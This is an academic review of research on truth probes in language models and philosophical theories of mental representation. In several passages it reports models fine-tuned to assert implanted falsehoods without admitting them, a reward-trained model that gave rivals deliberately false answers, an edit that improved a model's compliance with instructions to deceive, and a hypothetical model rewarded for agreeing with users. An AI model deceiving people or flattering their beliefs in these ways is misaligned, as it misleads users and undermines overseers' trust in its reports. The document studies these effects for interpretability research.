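In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to assert false facts, such as that Remain won the 2016 Brexit referendum. For each of 20 candidate facts, they first checked whether a truth probe could distinguish the true version from the false one in the original model. Twelve facts passed, with AUROCs of at least 0.75. The other eight scored 0.4 or less, and all concerned events after the model's training data ended. This check makes it less likely that a reversal in the probe's output after training is a probe error.

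The researchers produced the training answers in two ways. They either told the model to answer incorrectly on the basis of the false claim and never admit that it was false, or described a world in which the claim was true. They removed this text before training, so the model saw only questions and answers. Both methods produced models that asserted the false fact. The probe still ranked the true version above the false one, to varying degrees, in models trained with the first method, but usually ranked the false version higher in models trained with the second.

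So models that give the same wrong answer can belong in different rows of the table. A model whose probe still favours the truth belongs in the fourth row, and one whose probe favours the falsehood belongs in the first or second. Telling the first row from the second requires editing the feature, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues only read the probe.

They did find that the probe's reading predicts other behaviour. Among models trained by the first method, the more strongly the probe still favoured the truth, the more often the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The correlation was 0.96, leaving out one exception, Pluto. This suggests the probe picked up a real difference between the models, but that difference may not have caused the behaviour.

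Whether a model "treats" a statement as true can also depend on how a researcher asks. In another experiment, researchers trained the model on wrong answers in maths, trivia, cooking and sport. The model then gave similarly wrong answers in its own words, and the probe had more trouble telling these answers from true ones. But when the model had to choose from a list, it still gave the true answer a higher probability.

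In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used the Jacobian lens, a method that doesn't depend on truth labels. It estimates how an activation in a middle layer would affect the final layer and translates the result into words. They measured how strongly words like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in this translation for versions of Qwen3-8B that had each learned one false fact from 10,000 documents. These words appeared when a model processed false facts it had not been trained on, but not when it processed the one it had learned.

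This agrees with the probes and avoids the problem of labels. But Sutradhar and Roger fitted the lens to the original model, so training might have moved the signal for falsehood to a place where the lens can't detect it. The high readings for other false facts make a general failure unlikely, but they don't rule out one limited to the implanted fact.

### Old beliefs and popular misconceptions

Implanted facts are artificial, so it would help to know how probes score falsehoods that many people once believed. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied such falsehoods in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, including the claim, accepted by Darwin's contemporaries, that light travels through an invisible aether. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical characters and fitted a new truth probe to each trained model. They scaled the probe scores so that false statements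 averaged 0 and true ones 1.

| Training | Statements scored | Change in probe score | Defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | Beliefs of the character's era | +0.05 | 14% |
| Longer character training | Beliefs of the character's era | +0.12 | 62% |
| Harmful data that causes broad misalignment | Falsehoods about historical atrocities | +0.28 | 56% (all false statements tested) |

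Playing a character therefore changed the model's statements far more than the probe's readings. This is evidence against the rival interpretation that truth probes detect what the current speaker would assert. Slocum and colleagues' prompts did reverse the readings, but those prompts presented the falsehood as fact rather than just describing someone who would believe it.

After the shorter character training, the old beliefs scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for statements that were true both then and now. Training had added only 0.05, so the old beliefs must have scored about 0.38 before it. The original model may have given these beliefs some credence, or the probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds. Sturgeon and colleagues raise the second possibility. An intermediate probe score for a popular false belief is therefore weak evidence that a model has misrepresented it.

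There seems to be no comparable study of misconceptions that are still popular, such as the idea that people use only ten percent of their brains. Li and colleagues included such misconceptions in their steering experiment on TruthfulQA, but they didn't first check which statements the probes had misclassified.

### Making a model take back its answer

The experiment closest to Harding's full test concerns mistakes that models make on their own. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, asked Llama 3.1 8B and two other models questions like "Name a politician who was born in New York City". If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where Clinton was born. They kept the wrong answer only if the model's reply contradicted it, which showed that the model had the information to reject it. They then had the model continue writing from the wrong answer.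 Llama took the answer back 26% of the time.

Yang and Jia trained linear probes on 2,400 correct and incorrect answers to other quiz questions. The probes were poor at separating the model's correct answers from its wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers it would take back. This suggests the model often encoded its wrong answers as correct, although it could state the facts that refuted them.

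The probes were not simply detecting how probable an answer was, which is the alternative explanation Yu and colleagues proposed for probes of correctness. Yang and Jia estimated this probability by sampling five answers to each question and counting how often each answer recurred. The counts predicted retractions with an AUROC of only 0.53, though five samples give a rough estimate.

They then edited the activations at the end of each answer, using the average difference between correct and incorrect quiz answers. In one run they pushed every answer towards "incorrect", and in another they pushed every answer towards "correct". Harding's correct intervention would instead push each answer towards its true label, and we can work out its result by combining the two runs. The percentages below come from the reported precision and recall for Llama, assuming that half of the 1,202 test answers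 were wrong.

| Edit | Wrong answers taken back | Correct answers taken back | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 3% | 61% |
| All towards "incorrect" | 93% | 87% | 53% |
| All towards "correct" | 1% | 0% | 50% |
| Each towards its true label | 93% | 0% | 96% |
| Towards "incorrect" only where another probe flags an error | 74% | 17% | 78% |

The result in the fourth row is what we would expect if the model had misrepresented its wrong answers as correct. Edits in opposite directions also had opposite effects, which is one of the controls that a convincing repair needs.

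A smaller experiment on school maths problems is evidence that the edit does more than make the model more likely to write "is not". Yang and Jia took solutions in which Llama had made a mistake partway through, and pushed the activation at the mistake towards "incorrect". The model then reached the right answer in 20% of these cases. The edit contained no information about the right number, so the model must have worked it out again. A useful comparison would be how often a random edit of the same size has this effect.

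The main experiments also don't check Harding's control condition, which is of some concern because editing nearly all of Llama's layers made it write "nor" after its answers. Yang and Jia chose a narrower range of layers and a strength that kept the text natural, but these edits could still have changed other information without making the text unnatural. As in the LSTM experiment, some of the gains may also have come from strengthening a weak signal that was already right.

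### Right information, wrong output

In other cases, a probe finds the right answer in the activations although the model gives the wrong one. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, gave eight models 80 questions whose prompts contradicted common sense, for instance by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe recovered the answer that followed from the prompt at least 96.9% of the time, even though its training questions had all agreed with common sense. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. (The right answer here depends on what the prompt stipulates, so this is not quite a probe for truth.)

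Scores around 50% look more like guessing than like reverting to common sense, which is how Ding and Zhang describe the models' behavior. A model that always reverted to common sense would get nearly every question wrong.

In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction that carried the answer almost eliminated the difference between the model's predictions for pairs of opposite questions, so the direction had some effect on the output. But moving the activation along that direction barely changed accuracy. Copying in the whole activation from a matching common-sense question corrected 24 of 42 errors. That activation came from layer 27, near the end of the network, so it may have corrected them only because it already contained the answer.

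These errors fit the fourth row of the table, as does Jayabahu's reward-trained model, which gave rivals false answers while a probe could still find the true bit. Yang and Jia cite earlier studies, including one by Orgad and colleagues (2024), in which probes detected models' wrong answers well on data similar to the probes' training data. A probe that correctly flags an error is evidence against misrepresentation at that point in the network, but not proof, because later layers may use a second copy of the information that is wrong. BERT, for example, keeps redundant copies of a parse.

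### Better answers, worse predictions

Whether a correction improves the output depends on what the model is supposed to do. Suppose a model has encoded "People use only ten percent of their brains" as true, and a researcher edits the activation towards false. In a quiz, this might raise the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.6, which reduces the loss from 2.32 to 0.74 bits. By that measure, the original activation misrepresented the statement.

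Now suppose the task is to predict the rest of a blog post whose writer believes the myth. The next sentence is about unlocking the other 90%, and the same edit might lower the probability of its key word from 0.6 to 0.2. The loss on that word would rise from 0.74 to 2.32 bits, so correcting the activation would make the output worse, and the activation wouldn't count as a misrepresentation. If the writer debunked the myth instead, the edit should help with prediction too. Over a large collection of text, whether the activation counts as a misrepresentation would depend on how often writers repeat the myth and how often they correct it.

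Harding's task-relative tests allow for this, but the claim "the model misrepresents this statement" is then incomplete unless it specifies a task. The choice of task matters particularly for language models because their initial training rewards prediction. If correcting a feature consistently makes predictions worse, the feature may accurately represent something other than truth, such as what people who write about the topic tend to accept.

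Existing results depend on which measure is used. Pushing all of Llama's answers towards "incorrect" scores well if only retracted wrong answers count, but it reduces the share of right decisions from 61% to 53%. Similarly, Tiwari and colleagues' edit made answers less accurate but made the model better at following an instruction to deceive. No one seems to have measured how correcting a truth feature affects how well the model predicts text that contains popular errors.

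### An experiment still to do

Researchers have carried out the first part of the test by showing that probes can classify a false statement as true when a model has learned to treat it as true. Yang and Jia have carried out much of the second part for models' own wrong answers, but without the control condition. No one appears to have published an experiment showing that, for a false belief of known origin, correcting the truth feature while holding other properties steady improves the model's behaviour.

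Slocum and colleagues' models would suit this test. One of them has learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F, and a researcher could edit its activation for that claim towards false. The model should then reject the claim when asked about it and stop using 450°F in its code for the smart oven. The same edit applied to an implanted true fact should make the model's answers worse, and random edits of the same size should have neither effect. Probes for the topic and wording should give the same readings as before. If the direct answer changed but the oven code didn't, the edit would probably have changed only how the model answers questions about the claim.

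## Where the tests depart from consumer-based theory

Harding's tests don't depend on how the truth direction came to be in the model or what the layers that respond to it are for. A follower of Millikan or Shea would want to know both, and so could still doubt that the direction represents truth even if it passed all three tests in the cake experiment with every control in place.

### A vector with no history

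Harding lets the experimenter pick the task, while consumer-based theories derive a state's function from its past. A state can pass Harding's tests without counting as a representation under those theories, or the reverse.

Suppose an engineer edits a model's weights by hand so that the early layers add a vector to the activation when a statement about capital cities is true and subtract it when the statement is false. The later layers answer "true" when the vector has been added and "false" when it has been subtracted. A probe can detect which of the two happened, and removing the vector reduces the model's answers to chance. If the early layers wrongly add the vector for "Sydney is the capital of Australia", reversing it corrects the answer. The vector therefore passes all three tests as soon as the engineer has made the edit.

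Shea might accept the vector as a representation, since he allows functions that come from design. But if a disk error produced exactly the same weights by accident, neither training nor a designer would have put the vector there because of what it does. On Millikan's view, the vector would then have no function and therefore no content, even though the activations, answers and test results would be unchanged.

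This is a version of a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. As Landau and Keren explain, Shea accepts that this "Swampman" has no settled mental content until he acquires it by interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback. The corrupted model would likewise need some further training in which the vector helped it succeed. The disk error is far-fetched, but Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of one model component with random numbers and still found a direction in it that changed the model's answers.

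In the opposite case, training produces a feature that has no effect on the chosen task. Suppose a model has learned a truth direction because it helps predict later text, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' toy transformer, and a researcher tests the direction on the task of counting the words in a statement. Removing the direction doesn't change the model's answers, so it fails the use test. On Millikan's theory, the direction would still represent truth during the count, just as a bee's dance keeps its meaning when no other bee is watching.

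This second disagreement is mild, because a researcher can repeat the test on other tasks until one requires the direction. The first is deeper, because no task can show whether a vector has the right history.

### Where a model's functions could come from

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that pretraining, the initial training on existing text, is enough to give functions to a model's weights. Training keeps the configurations of weights that reduce prediction error, so a configuration's function is whatever it does to reduce that error. They don't think it matters that genetic mutations are random while training changes the weights in directions that lower error, because evolution and training both provide a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

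Another difference that might matter to Millikan is that successful hearts led to more hearts, while training adjusts a single network without reproducing it. Shea's theory avoids this problem because it counts learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right. Harding adds that selection also acts on whole models, since people soon stop using the less successful ones.

It is harder to say what function pretraining provides. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, summarises several recent answers. Ruyant concludes that language models represent a class of appropriate text, not the world. Havlík argues that their meanings can rest on a body of text. Grindrod draws on Millikan's account of why speakers and hearers keep reproducing a word, and argues that linguistic practice can settle what a model's words mean even if nothing settles the content of its internal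 states. A truth direction is an internal state, so Grindrod's argument could succeed without showing anything about it.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply to the view that models represent only text by arguing that representing the world may be a good way to predict text. For example, some grasp of physics would help in predicting a physics textbook. If training kept a feature because it tracked the world, tracking the world is part of the feature's function, even though the final goal was prediction.

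Fine-tuning may provide a closer link. Harding cites Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that it encourages models to perform tasks that involve the world itself. But this depends on what earns the reward. If the people who rate answers believe that we use only ten percent of our brains, they will reward a model for saying so, and training will favour whatever tracks the raters' opinions. Rewards based on whether a program works when it is run are much less exposed to this problem.

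Fine-tuning can also change what a model does with a feature without changing what the feature is about. Jayabahu's Gemma earned its reward by giving rivals the opposite of the true bit, which it could do reliably only if some part of it got the true bit right. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise argue that a model trying to deceive people also does better with true beliefs.

In-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, is the most doubtful source, because the weights don't change. Harding leaves open whether it counts. Yetman describes a suitable test case from Patel and Pavlick (2022). They gave a GPT model 60 examples that paired colour names with RGB codes, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen, and asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. In one version they reassigned the codes but kept the relations between the colours,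 so the model was unlikely to have seen the pairs in training. With these codes, the right name was among the model's top three answers 36% of the time, compared with 34% for the real codes and 13% for randomly shuffled ones.

Training can't have selected any internal state to record those particular pairs. But a bee's dance about a flower patch that opened this morning has a meaning even though the patch played no part in the bee's evolution, because selection favoured the general system of dancing. If pretraining favoured a general ability to learn new schemes from examples, the states that carry a new scheme could inherit their functions from that ability in the same way.

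### Consumers and their stand-ins

For Millikan, a state's content is the condition under which its consumer's response succeeds. Harding's use test requires only that the output get worse when the information is gone, which can happen for reasons unrelated to content. Yetman points out that someone could use a map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk. Taking the map away would leave the floor wetter, whatever streets were printed on it.

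Something similar could happen in a transformer. Most transformers rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer uses it. A feature that is large for true statements therefore makes everything else in the activation smaller after rescaling, and removing it could change the answers even if no later layer responds to it. Probes on the original activation might not detect this side effect, because it only arises at the rescaling.

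Harding guards against such cases by requiring that the output get worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If a researcher removed the information about whether the subject is singular and the model then split evenly between the two verbs, that would be evidence that the model had used the information. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not be evidence, no matter how badly it scored, because the model would still be choosing the singular. This requirement restores part of what consumer theorists want, but the experimenter has to know what the consumer should do with the information.

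The use test can misidentify what a feature represents when the consumer's past successes depended on something other than the property being tested for. Suppose reward training has taught a model to agree with whatever its users accept, and the later layers use some feature to decide when to agree. On a quiz about capital cities, where users are nearly always right, removing the feature makes the answers worse, just as removing a truth feature would. The feature therefore passes the use test for truth. On Millikan's theory, however, it would represent what users accept, because the later layers' success in training depended on that.

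It is also unclear what counts as the consumer in a transformer. Every later layer takes its input from the same residual stream, so one component might use a feature to predict whether a correction is coming, while another uses it to choose between "yes" and "no". If the two components succeed under different conditions, Millikan's approach could give the feature two contents. Harding avoids the problem by treating everything downstream as a single decoder.

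Harding's probes stand in for the ways a model's later layers might extract information. In consumer-based theory, a consumer succeeds by contributing to something the whole system achieves, but a probe only has to match the labels a researcher gave it. So a set of probes can agree perfectly about a property that those layers don't use.

Harding argues that a successful probe at least shows that a correlation is exploitable in Shea's sense. Shea requires the correlation to hold for a single underlying reason, and she takes good predictions on held-out inputs as the sign that it does. That evidence seems too weak. A probe trained to predict harm from colour on a mixture of Shea's green meat and green leaves would do well on held-out meat and leaves, although green indicates harm in each for unrelated reasons. A truth probe trained on a mixture of statements about cities and medicines could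 succeed in the same way. Success on many unfamiliar topics makes such a coincidence less likely.

### Errors without a fault

Toads snap at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. Suppose a researcher drags a small piece of dark cardboard past a toad, and the toad snaps at it. Has the toad made a mistake about the world, even though its eyes and brain are working normally?

As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the philosopher Karen Neander holds that the toad's perceptual state represents something small, dark and moving, because its function is to respond to such things. On that view, the toad saw the cardboard accurately but was unlucky that it wasn't food. Harding notes that philosophers who take this view usually hold that misrepresentation requires a malfunction, not just an unfavorable environment. The toad would be malfunctioning if the same state occurred in front of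 a large, pale rock.

On Millikan's approach, the state that makes a toad snap means that food is there, because snapping fed past toads when there was food in front of them. A toad that snaps at something inedible is therefore wrong. Shea's requirements seem to favour food as well, because the state's correlation with small, dark, moving things explains how toads get fed only if we add that such things are usually edible.

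Harding's third test can give either result, depending on the property the experimenter chooses. If the property is food, the true label for the cardboard is "no food". Correcting the state would stop the toad from snapping, which is an improvement, so the state misrepresented the cardboard. If the property is being small, dark and moving, the label is already right and there is nothing to correct. The experimenter therefore takes a side in the dispute between Millikan and Neander by choosing a property before the test begins.

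Slocum and colleagues' implanted facts raise the same problem. Their cake model learned normally from misleading documents. If the function of its truth direction is to respond to whatever the training text presents as fact, the direction is accurate when it marks 450°F as true, but if its function is to track truth, the direction is wrong. A researcher who uses true and false as the labels and scores the model on baking questions has already assumed that the direction's function is to track truth.

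Harding's formal test differs from all of these theories when errors cancel out. Suppose Shea's toy machine starts at position 3 and its charger is at position 10. The machine subtracts its position register from its charger register, gets 7, and drives the right distance. If noise adds 2 to both registers, they hold 5 and 12, but the difference is still 7 and the machine reaches its charger. The position register is wrong, but correcting it alone makes the difference 9 and sends the machine 2 units too far. Because the correction makes the output worse, the error doesn't count as misrepresentation under the formal test. As with harmless errors, Harding's informal account handles this case better.

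### When truth, opinion and probability coincide

Harding allows that the choice between two properties may be indeterminate when no edit can separate them. A consumer theorist could appeal to training, where properties that agree on every input in an experiment may have differed.

Suppose a model's training text contains 1,000 claims, and truth and popular opinion agree about 950 of them. The text's continuation always matches both on those 950. On the other 50, it matches popular opinion 40 times and truth 10 times. A feature that tracks opinion then gives the right prediction 990 times, and one that tracks truth gives it 960 times. Those 30 extra successes are a reason to say that training kept the feature as a record of opinion. Later fine-tuning on an accurate quiz would favour a feature that tracks truth, by 1,000 to 950 if the quiz covered the same claims, and might gradually change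 what the feature is about.

Shea requires that a correlation directly explain success, which strengthens the case for opinion. What a writer writes next depends on what the writer accepts. Truth affects this only by influencing what writers accept, just as brightness explained the toy machine's success only because it varied with position.

Taken strictly, though, this argument proves too much, because it implies that a child who learns the word "dog" from a parent's corrections has a concept of the things parents call dogs, not of dogs. The natural reply is that the child also meets dogs, which bark and bite whatever anyone calls them. Whether a similar reply works for a language model depends on how much of its training used feedback that doesn't depend on human opinion, such as whether its code ran.

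Consumer-based theory can also imply that a signal represents truth when the signal correlates more strongly with something else. Yu and colleagues suggested that correctness probes mainly detect how much probability a model gives to an answer. Suppose that is right, and that later layers use this signal to control whether the model answers firmly or hedges. A firm answer succeeds when it is correct, whatever probability the model gave it. Millikan could therefore hold that the signal means that the answer is correct, even though it tracks probability more closely, much as an animal's alarm can be about predators even when most alarms are false.

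Researchers who know a feature's history can therefore settle some cases that the tests leave open. They could save copies of a model during training and check, at the stage when a truth direction was forming, whether removing it hurt predictions more on text that followed truth or on text that followed opinion. If truth and opinion never differed in the training text, consumer theorists can't settle the case any better than Harding can, and Shea already accepts some indeterminacy of this kind.

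*Predictive processing and the representation wars* argues that theories based on function, including consumer-based ones, determine what a representation is about, and when it is wrong, only after somebody has established on other grounds that it is a representation. If this is right, a consumer theorist needs something like the use test too.

Knowing what a feature is about would not show that a model can correct its mistakes. Reynolds observes that a model trained only on text can inherit the effects of corrections people made before writing that text. After training, the model's answers can't reflect new facts unless the model has a current source of evidence, such as a search tool or the results of running its own code, so its truth direction could be about truth and still be out of date.

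### Yetman's four conditions

Other philosophers have proposed their own conditions. It helps to apply them to one example, the direction that Marks and Tegmark found in LLaMA-2 13B using statements about cities and their negations. This direction changed the model's verdicts on Spanish vocabulary, although they tested this with only one kind of question.

For Yetman, an internal state represents a feature of the world or of the input if it meets four conditions:

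- Information: the state carries information about the feature.
- Exploitability: the system can adjust its behaviour to the state in a way that fits the content, as a driver does with a map.
- Behavior: exploiting the information enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
- Role: the state is a working part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

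Marks and Tegmark's direction meets the first two conditions well and the fourth fairly well. It is unclear whether it meets the third, because one kind of question is a narrow basis for calling behaviour robust. Yetman proposes the conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary, so a direction that doesn't meet them all might still be a representation.

None of the four conditions involves history. The vector from the corrupted file would meet them all if it worked across enough situations, so Yetman is closer to Harding than to Millikan on the role of history.

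The fourth condition is supposed to stop a thing from counting as a representation of everything it carries information about. A printed map carries information about the ink available at the factory, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses the map to guide behaviour related to ink. The condition doesn't similarly exclude properties that a direction in a language model might represent instead of truth, such as how probable an answer is. A language model's output is a set of probabilities, so most of what it does is related to probability. A direction that carries information about both truth and an answer's probability could therefore meet all four conditions for both.

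Yetman's complaint that a task-relative representation explains too little is fair when the task is a single quiz. But Harding's tests also allow a researcher to include quizzes, conversations and summaries in one task, or to report results on twenty tasks. Yetman also has to decide which behaviour is related to truth, which is much like choosing a task. Answering a quiz clearly is related to truth, but it is less clear whether predicting the next line of a liar's speech is. The objection is still a good practical reason not to give a direction that works on one task the same label as one that works on many.

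### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set standards for something narrower, an internal state that plays the role of a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it asks | Evidence on truth directions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer | Good for simple facts |
| Coherence | Readings respect logic, survive rephrasing and extend to combined statements like "A and B" | Early probes failed on negation; later ones do better |
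| Uniformity | One way of decoding works across all subjects | Mixed; the best direction can differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities |
| Use | The model relies on the state as one relies on a belief | Good for true-or-false questions, thin elsewhere |

The accuracy standard follows a principle that Davidson applied to people. Someone interpreting a stranger's language has to assume that the stranger is mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking only for reasonable beliefs, since a model with misleading training data might reasonably believe falsehoods, but they decided that reasonableness is too hard to test. A model with one implanted falsehood can still meet the accuracy standard, because the standard applies to a suitable set of questions rather than to everything.

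Their use standard requires an edit to change more than the model's quiz answers. Suppose a model advises someone who is going out in the rain to take an umbrella instead of a newspaper. If a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should start to recommend the newspaper. Making the word "true" less likely wouldn't produce this result, because the model isn't being asked whether the statement is true.

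Coherence and uniformity have no counterpart in Harding's tests, which have to work for any property. Herrmann and Levinstein don't think coherence can separate truth from properties like "most Westerners believe this", which they say are also coherent. In some cases it can. Suppose a third of people accept both A and B, a third accept only A, and a third accept only B. Then two thirds accept A and two thirds accept B, but only one third accept "A and B". A direction that follows majority opinion would mark A and B each as true but "A and B" as false, which no direction for truth should do. To use this difference, researchers would need statements that divide people in this way, and well-known facts seldom do.

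Combined statements also matter to theories that do without consumers. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that some philosophers base content on a match in structure between internal states and what they represent, as with a map. A single truth direction has so little structure that it would fit equally well if the labels "true" and "false" were swapped. How a model handles combined statements can settle which end of the direction means "true", because swapping the labels turns "and" into "or".

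Williams and colleagues also distinguish a proposition from the attitude someone takes to it. Believing that the house is on fire is different from intending to set it on fire. A truth direction may be more like a mark that the model accepts a statement than a representation of truth. If so, Herrmann and Levinstein's standards suit it better than tests that treat truth as just another property of a sentence, like grammatical number. They regard a separate misrepresentation condition as redundant, since anything that can mark statements as true can also mark false ones as true.

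### Parallel proposals in neuroscience

Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain activity. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) warns against being too quick to call information found in a brain region a representation. The word implies that the activity serves to convey the information to other parts of the brain, which researchers would ideally check by controlling the activity and observing the effects. That is close to requiring Harding's first two tests.

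*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways scientists and philosophers use the word "representation" into three levels. At the first level, any state that carries information is a representation, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, or in a format the system could use, such as one a linear decoder can read. At the third, the system must actually use the information. A probe's success on held-out statements puts a truth direction at the second level. Marks and Tegmark's intervention is evidence for the third, at least on their question. Baker and colleagues think the levels suit different research, not that the higher ones are more correct.

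The first level doesn't allow for misrepresentation. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will reach left for an object on the right, but their brain activity carries as much information about the object's position as before. At the second level, Baker and colleagues describe two ways to allow for error, using the fact that people often see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responds to an outlet as it does to faces, scientists can call this a mistake by assuming either that the area's task is to identify people, or that the rest of the brain decodes the area in some simple way that can't always tell outlets from faces.

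The scientist supplies both assumptions, as in Harding's framework, and how the task is described makes a large difference. For a rat whose task is to get through a maze, the texture of the walls is irrelevant. If its task is to find food, texture may matter, because the rat might climb out.

*Situated Neural Representations* is closer to Millikan and Shea. It requires that the system has learned to activate a state in order to track a target, and that the state can guide behaviour towards that target when the system functions correctly. The vector from the corrupted file would not qualify, because nothing had learned to produce it. Marks and Tegmark's direction would qualify if training taught the model to track truth, but that condition again raises the problem of telling truth from opinion.

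### What Harding can say in reply

Harding wants the tests to be useful to philosophers who emphasise the consumer of a representation, as Millikan does, or its producer, as Neander does, and to those who think content depends on a state's role among other states. If she had built a particular kind of history into the tests, some of these philosophers could not have used them.

Letting the experimenter choose the task also makes sense because the tests are useful whether or not a language model's internal states mean anything apart from human interpretation, which philosophers dispute. If they do, researchers still need to find out which properties a given state represents, and if not, they need to explain why treating some states as representations helps to predict or repair a model's behaviour.

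The other part of her defence is that the evidence comes in degrees. Real experiments only approximate the tests, and they get closer as researchers try more probes and control for more properties. How close they need to get depends on what the researchers want to explain. This is a sensible answer to the complaint that no experiment meets the definitions exactly.

If truth and popular opinion coincide throughout a task, better probes and cleaner edits will strengthen the evidence that a direction represents truth and the evidence that it represents opinion equally. A researcher who wants results that bear on Millikan's or Shea's question can more usefully take the task from the model's own training. The inputs would be samples of its training text or its fine-tuning questions, including those where truth and opinion differ, and the goodness measure would be the loss or reward that shaped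 the weights. The use test would then measure whether a direction still contributes to the kind of success that training selected for.
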